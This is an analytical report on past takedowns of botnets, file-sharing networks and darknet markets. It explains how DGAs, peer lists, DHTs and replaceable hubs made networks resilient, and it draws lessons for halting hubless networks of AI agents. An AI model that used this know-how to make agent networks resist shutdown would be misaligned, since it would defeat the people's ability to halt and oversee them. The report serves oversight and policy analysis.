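# Takedowns of botnets, file-sharing networks and darknet markets, and what they imply for AI agent networks without a hub

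## The parts of a network that a takedown can act on

A takedown is an action by courts, police or companies to stop a computer network from working. The first big targets, around 2000, were services that let people copy music from one another's computers. The next were botnets, which are large groups of infected machines (bots) that carry out an operator's commands without their owners' knowledge, typically to send spam, steal passwords or flood a website with traffic until it fails. Since the early 2010s, police have also targeted darknet markets, which are trading sites, mostly for drugs, that buyers can reach only through an anonymity network such as Tor.

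Researchers and police kept attacking botnets' central servers, so some operators got rid of the servers. *SoK*, a 2013 survey by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues of botnets that work without a central server, describes this change.

People who build networks of AI agents can use the same design. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Agents can message each other and divide up work without relying on one central server. Whether anyone could halt such a network depends partly on the AI, but much of the question is about networks in general, and there are 25 years of takedown attempts to learn from.

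### Hubs and peers

A hub is a part of a network that the other parts need in order to find each other, get instructions or trade. In the simplest kind of botnet, the hub is a command server (often called a "C2 server"), which registers each new bot in a database, tracks its status and sends it orders. *Software Vulnerabilities, Banking Threats, Botnets and Malware Self-Protection Technologies* (2011) points out that such a botnet is easy to fight, because disabling the server neutralizes every bot at once.

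A peer is a machine that both requests and provides service, with no fixed server above it. In *Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Architecture*, a survey for the body that oversees the internet's technical standards, Camarillo (2009) uses this two-way exchange as the test of a peer-to-peer system, but concedes that the border is blurry because a system can have a few machines that break the rule and still count. Someone planning a takedown can't tell from the label "peer-to-peer" whether a network has a hub, because the usual classifications ignore how peers join. Engineers will call a system "pure" peer-to-peer even if every newcomer has to join through one central server.

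In a peer-to-peer botnet, the bots pass commands to each other. Each bot keeps a peer list, which contains the addresses of some other bots and is its only information about the network. To intercept this traffic, defenders set up a sinkhole, a machine they control that the bots connect to instead of the operator's. Sinkholes also work against server-run botnets, where defenders take over the address the bots use to find their server.

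### Five jobs

Camarillo breaks a peer-to-peer system into functions, including admitting members, discovering peers, indexing data, storing it and carrying messages, and notes that builders can centralize some of these and distribute others. This is also the right way to analyze a takedown target, but the list needs adjusting because criminal networks have to handle payments, which engineers designing a telephone system can ignore. Five functions cover the networks in this report.

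Members of a network have to find each other, or find the files and sellers they came for. If somebody directs the network, members have to receive instructions. The software has to run on machines. If the network exists to make money, it needs a way to move money. Members also need some way to trust that a command comes from the operator, that a file matches its name, or that a seller will send the goods.

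In the table, "central" means one operator or a few servers did the job, "spread" means the members did it among themselves, and a dash means the network had little or no need for it. The entries describe typical designs, and particular versions differ.

| Network | Finding members | Receiving instructions | Running on machines | Moving money | Establishing trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | Central | – | Spread | – | Central |
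| Gnutella | Spread | – | Spread | – | – |
| BitTorrent | Mixed | – | Spread | – | Mixed |
| Server-run botnet | Central | Central | Spread | Central | Central |
| Peer-to-peer botnet | Spread | Mixed | Spread | Central | Mixed |
| Tor-hosted market | Central | – | Central | Central | Central |

The first three rows are file-sharing systems, and they differ mainly in the first column. Napster's users kept the music on their own computers and copied it directly from one another, but the company's servers held the accounts, the searchable list of file names and the addresses of the people offering them, as the Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) describes. Gnutella had no such central list. Each peer had a record of only its own files, and peers passed searches on to one another. BitTorrent is a mixture, because a downloader can find others either through a server called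 a tracker or through a distributed hash table (DHT), a directory in which each of many peers stores a small share of the entries. Most BitTorrent users also rely on ordinary websites to find out which files exist and which are fakes.

Peer-to-peer botnets have "mixed" entries partly because the bots relay commands but one operator issues them. For this reason, Camarillo holds that such botnets don't meet the strict definition of peer-to-peer. Trust is also mixed. Nugache, an early example from 2006, accepted a command only if it was digitally signed with the operator's secret key, so an outsider who got into the network still couldn't give orders. The bots had no comparable check on each other. Rossow and colleagues argue that they can't have one, because vouching for every member would require a central authority, which the design exists to avoid. Anyone who learns the protocol can therefore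 pose as a bot.

A network can also have central parts that it can lose with little harm. Five of the eight peer-to-peer botnet families that Rossow and colleagues compare kept some central servers, for instance to collect stolen data. Shutting those servers down usually achieved very little, because the operator could use the peer-to-peer layer to point the bots at new ones. The original servers weren't hubs in the sense that matters for a takedown, since the network could replace them faster than anyone could seize them.

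Sality combined a peer-to-peer network with web domains that could be seized. It ran from 2003 until a joint operation on 31 August 2026, and Rossow and colleagues list it as one of three purely peer-to-peer families. Its bots had no command server, but they passed each other web addresses from which to download more malicious programs. According to Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (2026), investigators in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania seized the domains that hosted those programs, while the security company CrowdStrike attacked the peer lists. With the seizure alone, the operator could probably have just announced a new address, but the attack on the peer lists was taking away the means of announcing one.

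The "running on machines" column matters most for AI agents. Almost any infected home computer can run a bot, but a capable language model needs far more computing power. An agent can send its requests to a company that hosts the model, but the company can refuse to serve it. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A group of agents might therefore have no server for messages or instructions and still all depend on the same supplier.

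### What Tor hides, and who does the taking down

A darknet market hosted on Tor is a central server with a hidden location, although people often group such markets with peer-to-peer networks as "decentralized". The operator's machines hold the listings, the accounts, the sellers' ratings and, in most markets, the buyers' money while an order is on its way. Tor makes those machines hard to find, but police who do find them can stop all trade on the site at once. They could never do that to Gnutella, which had no central server, even though its users' internet addresses were visible. The many market seizures are therefore little evidence of how well a network without a hub would hold up.

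Private organizations, as well as police, can take down networks. A civil suit brought down Napster. Patel (2000), the trial judge, records that A&M Records and seventeen other record companies filed the complaint on 6 December 1999, alleging copyright infringement and unfair competition. In May 2026 CrowdStrike, Google and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation disrupted Glassworm, a botnet that infected software developers' computers. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes their joint strike on the four channels through which the operators reached their bots. The company counts it as an advantage that such strikes don't need years of court proceedings.

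Many operations involve both government agencies and private companies. When the US Justice Department announced the Sality operation, it credited CrowdStrike's staff with executing the sinkhole in collaboration with the department, the FBI and others. Public authorities and companies have different powers. A court can order a defendant to stop if the defendant is known and within its reach. A company can cut off accounts on its own platform the same day without knowing who is behind them, but it can't arrest anybody, and it needs help or legal authority to act outside its own systems.

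### Severing a network and removing it

Most botnet takedowns cut the machines off from the operator. Removing the software from the machines is a separate and much slower task.

The best evidence for this concerns Conficker, a worm that first appeared in November 2008 and spread to millions of Windows computers. Its bots checked a daily changing list of domain names for orders. An industry group worked out the list in advance, registered or blocked the names, and pointed many of them at sinkholes. By the spring of 2009 the attackers had lost control of most of their botnet. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed almost six years of the sinkholes' logs and found that nearly a million machines were still infected. Several countries had set up national centres to notify the owners and help them clean up, but across the 62 countries compared, these centres had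 no visible effect. Cleanup seemed to be slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP, so people may have been discarding old machines faster than anyone was cleaning them.

There are reasons to think infected machines still matter after a takedown has cut them off from their controllers. The attackers can regain control. In March 2009 the group blocking Conficker's domains made two small errors, and the attackers reached part of the botnet and updated it to a version that was harder to block. A machine with an old infection is also likely to get new ones, and Asghari and colleagues found machines that carried both Conficker and GameoverZeus, a later botnet built for bank fraud.

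Infected machines still need cleaning after a takedown cuts off the operator. For its last eight years, Sality mainly installed a program that watches the clipboard for a cryptocurrency address and swaps in the operator's own. The sinkhole stops the operator from sending anything new, but it does not uninstall that program, which needs no further orders. The Shadowserver Foundation has therefore been working with internet providers to find the infected machines and warn their owners. After the Glassworm takedown, CrowdStrike published the address that the cut-off machines now contact and told organizations to treat any connection to it as an infection that needs immediate cleaning.

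This distinction is likely to matter more for AI agents. A bot that has lost its operator mostly waits, while an agent still has its last goal and a model that can work out what to do next.

### Judging whether a takedown worked

Takedown announcements normally come within days and report success. Later evidence is more useful because it can show whether the activity stopped, how long the network took to regain its former size, whether the activity moved elsewhere, and what harm the operation did to bystanders.

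*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) examines three operations that spread malicious software and that police and companies had attacked in late 2015. Using download records from 12 million customers of the security company Symantec, the study found that the operators' responses included moving their infrastructure, which criminologists call displacement, and carrying on in defiance. It also cites an earlier study by Edwards and colleagues, who modelled the spam coming from individual internet providers before and after a series of takedowns. Most of those takedowns had minimal effect after six weeks. The ones in which the authorities seized something had the most lasting effect. A takedown in one region sometimes lowered crime in another and sometimes raised it. An assessment made in the first month, or in only one country, could therefore easily have been wrong.

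Harm to bystanders gets the least attention. Camarillo complains that many people in the industry treat "peer-to-peer" as a synonym for "illegal", and lists game updates, live television and copies of Linux among the things these networks carry lawfully. Glassworm's operators hid the addresses of their servers in the titles of Google Calendar events and in BitTorrent's DHT, among other places. Shutting down either service would have cut that channel, but it would also have disrupted the service for a very large number of people who had nothing to do with the botnet.

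A botnet's size is hard to measure, which makes its recovery hard to measure too. Sality had "over 15,000" infected machines, according to CrowdStrike. Europol, the EU's police agency, speaks of more than a million at the botnet's peak and links over 11 million internet addresses to it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet* reports. These figures are compatible because they count different things at different times. Addresses are a poor measure of the number of machines because many providers keep giving the same computer a new one; Asghari and colleagues note that the count can be off by a factor of ten within days. Counts can also be too low. Researchers who map a peer-to-peer botnet by asking each bot for its peer list never reach the bots behind firewalls, and Rossow and colleagues found that this can make a botnet look a hundred times smaller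 than it is. A before-and-after comparison is useful only if both counts used the same method.

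## Shutting down file-sharing services through the courts

A court order can halt a network only if the defendant controls a hub. Napster controlled the index, and every search went through it.

### Napster's index

The Ninth Circuit's 2001 ruling describes how a Napster download worked. A user put music files in a folder and logged in. Napster's program checked that the files had the right format and sent their names to the company's servers, which added them to a directory of files available at that moment. When another user searched for a song or an artist, a server compared the search terms with the file names and sent back a list of matches. The searcher chose one, the server supplied the internet address of the computer that had it, and the two computers connected directly to copy the file.

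Napster relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision that had protected Sony, a maker of video recorders, because people could also use the machines lawfully. The appeal judges agreed that a company isn't liable just because people can misuse its network, but they thought the record companies would probably win at trial, largely because of Napster's index of file names. The industry's trade association had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files, and Napster could have blocked the people offering them. Napster also stood to profit from the copying and had reserved the right to close any account, so it had a duty to police its premises, which the judges said included the index.

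The order that followed required the record companies to give Napster the artist, the title, a certificate of ownership and at least one file name under which the song had appeared in the index, for each song they wanted blocked. Napster then had to keep searching the index and block every file that contained the song. Napster told the court that it was also blocking searches for the names of infringing files. But users chose their own file names, so they could get a song past the filter by altering the spelling.

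FindLaw's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*, a second appeal ruling from March 2002, describes how this ended. After three months of monitoring, the trial judge decided that Napster still wasn't complying. By then the company had switched off file transfers itself to install a better filter, which recognized songs by their sound. The judge ordered it to keep transfers off until it had done everything possible to block every song it had been notified about. The appeal judges upheld that order, and Napster filed for bankruptcy in June 2002.

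The court didn't have to find any of Napster's users. Millions of people still had the program and their music, but without the company's servers they couldn't use the program to see who else was online. Some people ran unofficial servers that worked with the program, and rival companies used those servers to recruit Napster's users.

### Gnutella's flooded search

Programmers at Nullsoft, which AOL owned, released Gnutella in March 2000. AOL withdrew it within about a day, but people had already downloaded it, and other programmers worked out the protocol and wrote compatible software.

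*Mapping the Gnutella Network*, by Ripeanu, Foster and Iamnitchi, explains how Gnutella worked. A new peer first contacted one of a few well-known machines that were almost always online, and through it found other peers to connect to. To search, a peer sent a message to all its neighbours. Each neighbour compared the search words with the names of its own files and forwarded the message to its other neighbours, which did the same. Every message had a limit on the number of hops it could travel and a random identifier, so that peers could recognize and drop copies of messages they had already forwarded. Answers went back along the path the search had taken, and the searcher then downloaded the file directly from the peer that had it.

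*Gnutella Can't Scale*, an analysis by Jordan Ritter, one of Napster's founding developers, works out how far such a search could get. Suppose every peer has n neighbours. The search reaches n peers on the first hop. Each of them forwards it to n − 1 others, since there's no point in sending it back where it came from, and so on at every further hop. After T hops the number of peers reached is at most

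n × [1 + (n − 1) + (n − 1)² + … + (n − 1)^(T − 1)].

With 4 neighbours and 7 hops, this is 4 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729) = 4 × 1,093 = 4,372 peers. With 5 hops, the setting Ritter gives for the first release, it is 484. The formula doesn't depend on the total size of the network, so if every peer had four neighbours, a 7-hop search would reach at most 4,372 peers whether the network had ten thousand members or ten million. The true reach would be lower, because in a real network many paths lead to the same peer.

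Raising the limits makes the traffic grow as fast as the reach. Ritter's example is a search for "grateful dead live", which fits in a message of only 83 bytes. With 8 neighbours and 7 hops it could reach about 1.1 million people, which he considered comparable to Napster. Forwarding that one message would then generate about 90 megabytes of traffic, and the replies would bring the total to roughly 800 megabytes. He concluded that Gnutella would never scale. (He had held the analysis back for months, partly because he was one of the leaders of its main competitor.)

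Measurements from the same period were less discouraging. Ripeanu and colleagues mapped the Gnutella network with a program that collected each peer's list of neighbours. They found that the largest connected group grew from 2,063 machines in November 2000 to 48,195 in May 2001, and that more than 95% of pairs were at most seven hops apart. That is far better coverage than the formula gives for peers with four neighbours each, probably because some peers had many more. Traffic was still a serious burden. The researchers estimated that a network of 50,000 peers would generate about a gigabit per second, not counting file downloads. Later versions reduced the load by having better-connected peers handle the searches, and by about 2005 Gnutella had around 2 million users online at once.

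A court couldn't do much to shut down a network like Gnutella. Around 40% of the machines left within four hours anyway, and the rest found new neighbours. Removing a few well-connected peers can break up some kinds of network, but Ripeanu and colleagues found that Gnutella depended on such peers less than theory would predict.

### How BitTorrent finds a file

BitTorrent separates finding out which files exist from finding the people who have them. Torrent sites, which are ordinary searchable websites, handle the first task. For each item, they offer a small torrent file or a link containing a 160-bit number. This number, called an infohash, is computed from a description of the content and identifies exactly one version of the item. The downloader's program then has to find other people with the same infohash. It downloads different pieces of the file from several of them at once, checks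 each piece against a fingerprint, and uploads the pieces it already has to others.

A tracker keeps a list of who is currently sharing the files identified by each infohash. Napster's servers also did this, among other things. A court can order a tracker's operator to switch it off. The distributed hash table (DHT) spreads the same lists over the users' own machines.

In *BEP 5*, the official specification, every machine in the DHT has a random 160-bit number from the same range as the infohashes, so a program can calculate how close a machine is to an infohash. It compares the two numbers bit by bit, writes a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they agree (an operation called XOR), and reads the result as an ordinary number, which is the distance. With four bits instead of 160, a machine numbered 1001 is at distance 0010, or 2, from the infohash 1011, while a machine numbered 0011 is at distance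 1000, or 8. The entry for an infohash belongs on the machines closest to it. Every program does the same calculation and gets the same answer, so no one has to assign the entry to those machines.

To look up an infohash, a program needs to find those machines without a list of the whole network. Its own list contains many machines with numbers close to its own and only a few far away. Under Tixati's *Peer Database*, a specification by the maker of a BitTorrent program, it first queries the eight machines on its list that are closest to the infohash. According to Tixati's *Get Peers*, a machine that has the entry returns the addresses of people sharing the file. Otherwise it returns the closest machines on its own list, and the program queries those next. Each round typically at least halves the distance to the target, so about 20 rounds should be enough in a network of a million machines,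 whereas a Gnutella search would have to flood a large part of that network.

The program then adds its own address to the entry on the closest machines. Those machines delete the address after 25 minutes unless the program renews it, so people who go offline soon disappear from the list. The entry moves to other machines as members come and go. Anyone can store an entry, which is how the Glassworm botnet was able to use the DHT.

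A DHT lookup works only with the exact infohash, so someone who wants a particular film still has to get its infohash from a torrent site. The DHT made trackers much less important, but it left the sites as a target.

### The companies behind the software

Gnutella had no central index to seize, but companies distributed the programs people used to reach it and earned money from them. Film and record companies sued StreamCast, whose program Morpheus ran on Gnutella, and Grokster, whose program ran on a network called FastTrack. FastTrack put temporary indexes on some users' computers, so it had no central index either.

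At first this design protected the companies. Law Journal Newsletters' *Why Grokster Stands Where Napster Fell* (2003) reports the trial court's reasoning that people could keep sharing files without interruption even if both companies switched off every computer they controlled. The companies learned about infringing files too late to act. An appeals court agreed in 2004.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that result in June 2005, in *MGM v. Grokster*. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court held that anyone who distributes a product with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright is liable for the resulting infringement, whatever lawful uses the product has. The evidence of intent was strong. StreamCast had set up Napster-compatible servers to attract Napster's users, and an executive wrote of being positioned to capture "the flood of their 32 million users".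 Neither company had tried to filter anything, and both earned more from advertising as copying increased. The Court also recognized that copyright owners wanted to sue distributors because it may be impossible to enforce the law against so many individual infringers, which leaves the distributor as the only practical target.

The ruling sent the case back to the lower court, but Grokster settled that November for $50 million. Fox News reported that people who already had the program weren't expected to notice any immediate change. The effect on other companies was larger. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that since the June ruling, a number of file-sharing firms had disavowed their pasts and joined the entertainment industry in trying to get people to pay.

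### LimeWire's off switch

LimeWire was the most popular Gnutella program in the United States, and its closure is the best test of what a court can do to a network that needs no central server. A federal judge found the company liable in May 2010. On 26 October she issued a permanent injunction, to which both sides had consented, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Arista Records LLC v. Lime Wire LLC* (2010). The company had to stop distributing the program and give users a tool to uninstall it. It also had to disable the "searching, downloading, uploading, file trading, and/or file distribution functionality" of copies people already had (quoted in InformationWeek's *LimeWire Ordered To Shut Down*).

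LimeWire met that last requirement, even though it had told the court in 2008 that it couldn't alter or disable the program remotely and that users could carry on if the company went out of business. Freedom to Tinker, a technology policy blog at Princeton, explains how in a 2011 post. LimeWire programs regularly fetched a settings file from the company, and the file could announce a new version. From July 2010, a copy that received this announcement would stop working until the user installed the update. In October the company announced a new version but never released it, which shut off most LimeWire users.

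LimeWire therefore had a hub. Gnutella's searches and transfers didn't depend on the company, but most people reached Gnutella with software that the company could control through its update system.

The same settings file had also contained a list of addresses that LimeWire programs refused to connect to. The company used the list to keep out spammers, including people who flooded the network with fakes to frustrate music sharing. In the final version of the file, the list was empty. Many users moved to FrostWire, another Gnutella program, but its developers had much less money and didn't take over the work of blocking spammers. Spam returned, and in June 2011 the developers announced that they would drop Gnutella and concentrate on BitTorrent. The post's author had argued two years earlier that an open file-sharing network can't last without someone to keep spammers out. This case fits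 his argument well, though it doesn't prove it.

Some users got around the shutdown. Within weeks, anonymous developers released a "Pirate Edition" of LimeWire that disabled the company's remote settings and did not depend on its servers. MTLR's *LimeWire Pirates* notes that LimeWire got a court order against the website offering it, but copies kept circulating through BitTorrent.

TechSpot's *Just 9% of US Internet users were P2P music pirates in Q4* reports a survey of US internet users by the market research company NPD, based on 5,549 questionnaires completed in January 2011. The share who got music from peer-to-peer services was 9% in the last quarter of 2010, down from 16% three years earlier. *Music Piracy Down After LimeWire Closure* gives a figure of 12% for the quarter just before, so more than half of the fall happened while LimeWire was still running. Some reports nevertheless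 attributed the whole seven-point fall to LimeWire's closure.

A drop of three points in one quarter is still large. LimeWire's share of these users fell from 56% to 32%, while FrostWire's rose from 10% to 21% and that of µTorrent, a BitTorrent program, rose from 8% to 12%. Because the group as a whole was shrinking, the alternatives gained fewer users than these shares suggest. As a proportion of all internet users, LimeWire fell from nearly 7% to about 3%, while FrostWire gained less than one percentage point and µTorrent hardly anything. Most of the people who left LimeWire don't appear to have replaced it, at least in the first two months. The survey can't show whether they came back later, and some people may have been reluctant to admit to file sharing after a well-publicized court case.

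### Users, torrent sites and internet providers

Record companies also sued the people sharing the files. From September 2003 to the end of 2008, their trade association took legal action against about 35,000 Americans. A survey by the Pew Internet & American Life Project found that the share of internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in the spring of 2003 to 14% at the end of the year. Pew also published figures from comScore, which tracked what was running on people's computers. These showed that the number of Kazaa users fell by only about 15% over the year, when Kazaa was the most popular program. The lawsuits probably put people off downloading, but part of the drop in the survey must have come from people not admitting that they still did it.

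Torrent sites were the obvious targets in actions against BitTorrent. Swedish police raided The Pirate Bay's hosting company on 31 May 2006 and seized its servers, but the site was back within three days. Courts later convicted several of the people behind it, and the site still continued. Another raid in December 2014 took it offline for about seven weeks, and other groups put up copies during that time.

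The operators had made the site easier to copy. They closed their tracker in 2009 because the DHT could replace it, and in 2012 they replaced most of their torrent files with links that contain little more than the infohash. A user then showed that the links for the whole site fitted into a file of about 90 megabytes. Anyone with such a backup can restore the index on a new server. Nobody outside Napster had a copy of its index, which changed whenever someone logged in or out.

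KickassTorrents was probably the most visited torrent site in the world in July 2016, when US prosecutors charged its alleged owner, Polish police arrested him, and the authorities seized its domain names. Former staff revived the discussion forum within months, but the original site never came back.

The evidence is better for kino.to, a German site that police closed in June 2011. It offered links to films for streaming rather than torrents, but its users faced the same choice of finding another source, paying or giving up. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2018), Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert followed the web browsing of about 5,000 Germans and compared kino.to's users with other people before and after the closure. The users' piracy fell by about 30% in the first four weeks, while their use of licensed services rose by only 2.5%. Piracy then recovered. New sites had appeared, and the audience,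 once mostly kino.to's, was now split between several of them. The researchers thought this would make the next closure more expensive.

Courts can also order internet providers to block a site instead of acting against the site itself. *Baywatch* (Poort, Leenheer and colleagues, 2014) studied the effect of Dutch orders to block The Pirate Bay, using consumer surveys and measurements of how many BitTorrent users had Dutch addresses. A small group of respondents said they had cut down on downloading from illegal sources or stopped, but the study found no lasting effect on the percentage of the Dutch population that downloaded from them.

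*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) found much the same thing in Britain when providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012. Its users visited other pirate sites more, or services for getting around blocks, and didn't use legal sites any more than before. The paper also covers two later rounds of orders, against 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014. After the 2014 round, piracy decreased among people who had used the blocked sites, and their use of legal subscription services rose by 7% to 12%. The film industry's trade association helps to fund the research centre behind the study, which is a reason for some caution, though the industry wouldn't have wanted the 2012 result. Blocking one site probably had less effect because users could find another in a few minutes, while blocking 53 at once also removed the familiar alternatives.

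### Whether decentralization won

No court has shut down Gnutella or BitTorrent's DHT, and it is hard to see whom a judge could order to do it. In the popular version of this history, every court victory pushed people to a network that was harder to attack, until the courts ran out of targets, and that is right about the protocols.

The rest of the history fits less well with the idea that decentralization protects a network. Gnutella was more decentralized than BitTorrent, but it lost its users when a single company closed. BitTorrent took over even though it relied on trackers and torrent sites, which, as Freedom to Tinker pointed out in 2011, made it more like Napster than like Gnutella. These central parts were easy to replace and were spread over many countries, so a user who lost one site could go to another and connect to the same people as before. I would therefore attribute BitTorrent's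 survival at least as much to replaceable hubs as to decentralization.

Legal services became cheap and convenient over the same years that music piracy declined, which is also a strong alternative to enforcement as an explanation for the long decline. Aguiar and Waldfogel, in *As Streaming Reaches Flood Stage, Does It Stimulate or Depress Music Sales?* (2018), found that Spotify's growth displaced both piracy and paid downloads. Spotify didn't open in the United States until July 2011, too late to explain the drop around LimeWire's closure, but it may well be why so few former LimeWire users later went back to file sharing.

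BitTorrent remains large, though less prominent than it was. In 2013, Wang and Kangasharju measured well over ten million machines in its DHT at a time. By 2024, the network equipment company Sandvine no longer ranked BitTorrent as the largest source of upload traffic, a position it had held for years. Court orders have had the least effect on the people who stayed, who are presumably the most willing to look for a new site when an old one disappears. The orders worked better on casual users, who had one familiar program or site and often didn't replace it.

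## Seizing botnet command servers and domain names

Botnet operators are usually anonymous, and many live where no US or European court can reach them, so a judge can't simply order them to stop, as one ordered Napster to. But an operator with command servers has to run them on somebody's machines, usually a hosting company's, and normally registers domain names so the bots can find the servers. Most seizures work through hosting companies and domain registries, which have known addresses and can receive court orders.

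### From finding the servers to warning the victims

Investigators first work out which servers and domain names the bots use. They run a copy of the malware on an isolated computer and record what it contacts, but this reveals only the names in use at the time. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to find others with a database of past domain lookups. If a bot uses one domain on Monday and another on Tuesday, and both lead to the same internet address, an investigator who knows the first can search the database for that address and find the second.

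Their system then runs the malware twice more while making its servers appear to be offline, first for a set time and then for twice as long. If both runs produce the same few extra names, the malware has a fixed list of backup servers. If the longer run produces many more, the malware is generating names or searching for peers. The method correctly classified 97% of 595 samples, though the researchers seem to have tuned it on the same samples.

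Once they have a warrant or a civil order, investigators try to get every hosting company and registry to act at nearly the same time, because an operator with one surviving server can use it to send the bots a new address. Operators can also react quickly. On 19 May 2025, the US Justice Department seized two of the domains where customers logged in to Lumma, a password-stealing program that its makers rented to other criminals. The operators announced three replacements the next day, and the department seized those the day after.

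A hosting company can disconnect a server or let police copy its disks, which often hold stolen passwords and lists of victims. For a domain, the registry changes the name's entry so that it leads to a sinkhole. The registry is the company that keeps the master list of names with a particular ending, such as .com.

Zeigast's *Conficker Sinkhole* explains how one sinkhole worked. The defenders set up three name servers for each domain, which directed the bots to a specially built web server. The bots requested instructions from it and received none, but each request revealed the bot's internet address. The defenders could then pass the addresses to internet providers, which could identify the customers using them.

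Companies that defenders rely on can also undermine a takedown. According to Nadji and colleagues, the operators of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, bribed a registrar (a company that sells domain names) to give them back control of a domain.

### Warrants and civil orders

To get a warrant to seize a domain or server in the United States, prosecutors have to show a judge probable cause that somebody used it to commit a crime. The company that runs the .com registry is in Virginia, so a US court can order it to redirect any .com name, wherever the name's owner lives. US courts can't do this with .ru names, because a Russian registry controls them. Police use similar warrants against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks.

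Searching or changing the infected machines requires a different warrant, under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Until December 2016, magistrate judges could, with few exceptions, authorize searches only within their own district. The country has 94 districts, and a large botnet may have machines in all of them. An amendment now allows one judge to authorize remote searches in other districts if someone has used technology to conceal where a computer is. A judge can also do so when investigating damage to computers in five or more districts, which a botnet nearly always involves. Investigators still need probable cause and must make reasonable efforts to give the owners a copy of the warrant, which they can send electronically.

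Private companies use civil lawsuits to seize botnet servers and domains. Microsoft has repeatedly sued unknown botnet operators as "John Does", typically alleging computer fraud and misuse of its trademarks. It asks for a temporary restraining order without telling the defendants, because a warning would give them time to move. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it, and the company can then ask for a longer injunction. The operators rarely appear in court, so usually nobody challenges the company's list of domains.

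Nadji and colleagues are uneasy about this. Microsoft filed for all three orders they studied under seal, so the public couldn't see them at the time. One order also covered any name "later determined to be associated with malware activity", which left Microsoft to decide what else to redirect. The researchers suggest having independent arbitrators make quick decisions, as they already do in trademark disputes over domain names. That system handled more than 2,500 cases in its first year.

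### Domain generation algorithms and Conficker

A domain generation algorithm is code that makes every bot compute the same changing list of domain names to check for commands. It usually uses the date as input, so the list is different every day. The operator runs the same code in advance, picks a name that the bots will try next week, and registers it shortly before then. Seizing yesterday's name doesn't help because the bots have moved on to a new list, so defenders extract the code from a captured copy of the malware and try to claim future names before the operator does.

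Conficker, the worm from the first section, is the best-known case. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, the first version generated 250 domain names a day and tried them every three hours. A second version, released on 29 December 2008, generated its own 250 a day, so defenders had about 500 names a day to cover.

At first a small company, Support Intelligence, bought Conficker's domain names at its own expense. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) puts the cost at thousands of dollars a day. In February 2009 ICANN, the organization that coordinates the domain name system, agreed to waive its fees, and the registries themselves began blocking the names.

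The worm's authors responded with Conficker C, which from 1 April 2009 generated 50,000 names a day. Each bot tried only 500 of them. Symantec found that it did so once a day and that every machine chose a different random 500. A given bot therefore had a 500 in 50,000 chance, or 1%, of trying any particular name. If the operator registered one name from each day's list, the share of bots reached at least once after n days would be

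1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This reaches 1% of the bots after one day, 26% after 30 days and 50% after 69 days, assuming every bot is online daily. The earlier versions were faster because each bot tried the whole list, so a single name could in principle reach every bot in a day.

An operator in a hurry could register 100 names in one day and reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of the bots. The new design made the operator's work only somewhat harder, but it made the defenders' work a hundred times larger. Their task is much harder because the operator can use any name they miss. If they block 99% of the list, 500 names remain, and an operator who registers them all can reach more than 99% of the bots that day.

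The names also had more than a hundred different endings, many of them belonging to individual countries. ICANN had less than three weeks to contact the registries. Piscitello (2010), a member of ICANN's security staff, reports in *Conficker Summary and Review* that some registries wouldn't block anything without a court order. Even a day's delay mattered because the list of names changed daily. Afilias, which ran several registries, told InternetNews (*Conficker*) that it had blocked over 300,000 names by the end of March and expected to pass a million within the year.

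Some of the generated names already belonged to somebody. The defenders had to check each one, and they wrongly shut down a few legitimate sites, which they promptly restored.

Nadji and colleagues write that the defenders registered all 50,000 names a day. This is probably an overstatement, because The Rendon Group interviewed the people involved and reports that a few countries refused because of their own laws. The blocking still seems to have kept the operators from controlling most of the botnet, even though the defenders missed two names in March. But Piscitello concludes that blocking "does not scale", because malware writers can lengthen the list of names more easily than registries can keep up with it.

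Conficker C's operators didn't need the domains. Its bots could pass updates directly to one another, and in April 2009 some of them received a version that installed a spam program and fake antivirus software. SRI International, a research institute, pointed out that defenders had no equivalent way to block updates sent through the peer network. Some defenders suspected that the 50,000 names were mainly meant to waste their time.

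### How long the seizures lasted

Most of the botnets and malware services in this table came back within a year. The last column gives the first clear sign of a return, or of recovery where somebody measured it.

| Date | Target | Action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | McColo, a host for several botnets | Internet providers disconnected it | One botnet back under its operators' control after about two weeks; spam back to its old level after about four months |
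| January 2021 | Emotet | Police in several countries took over its servers | New version after ten months |
| August 2023 | Qakbot | The FBI and partners took over its servers and sent an uninstaller | Small new campaign after three and a half months |
| May 2025 | Lumma | Microsoft and police seized or blocked about 2,300 domains | Close to its earlier activity within two months |
| May 2025 | DanaBot | Police seized servers; US prosecutors charged 16 people | New version after about six months |

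The internet providers of McColo, a Californian hosting company, cut it off without a court order after a journalist showed them what it was hosting. Spam worldwide fell by as much as two thirds, then recovered as botnets moved to other hosts. Srizbi, one of the largest of these botnets, had a backup domain generation algorithm that gave its bots new domain names to contact. For about two weeks, the security company FireEye registered those names before the operators could. The Rendon Group reports that FireEye then couldn't afford to continue, and the operators regained control of the botnet.

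Emotet infected computers through email attachments, and its operators sold access to them to other criminals. It returned in November 2021, when machines infected by another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version. The operators had lost the old network, but they still had the program and their business contacts. By March 2022 the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines. US authorities had put the number at 1.6 million over the nine or so months before the takedown, so the botnet had recovered, but probably only partly.

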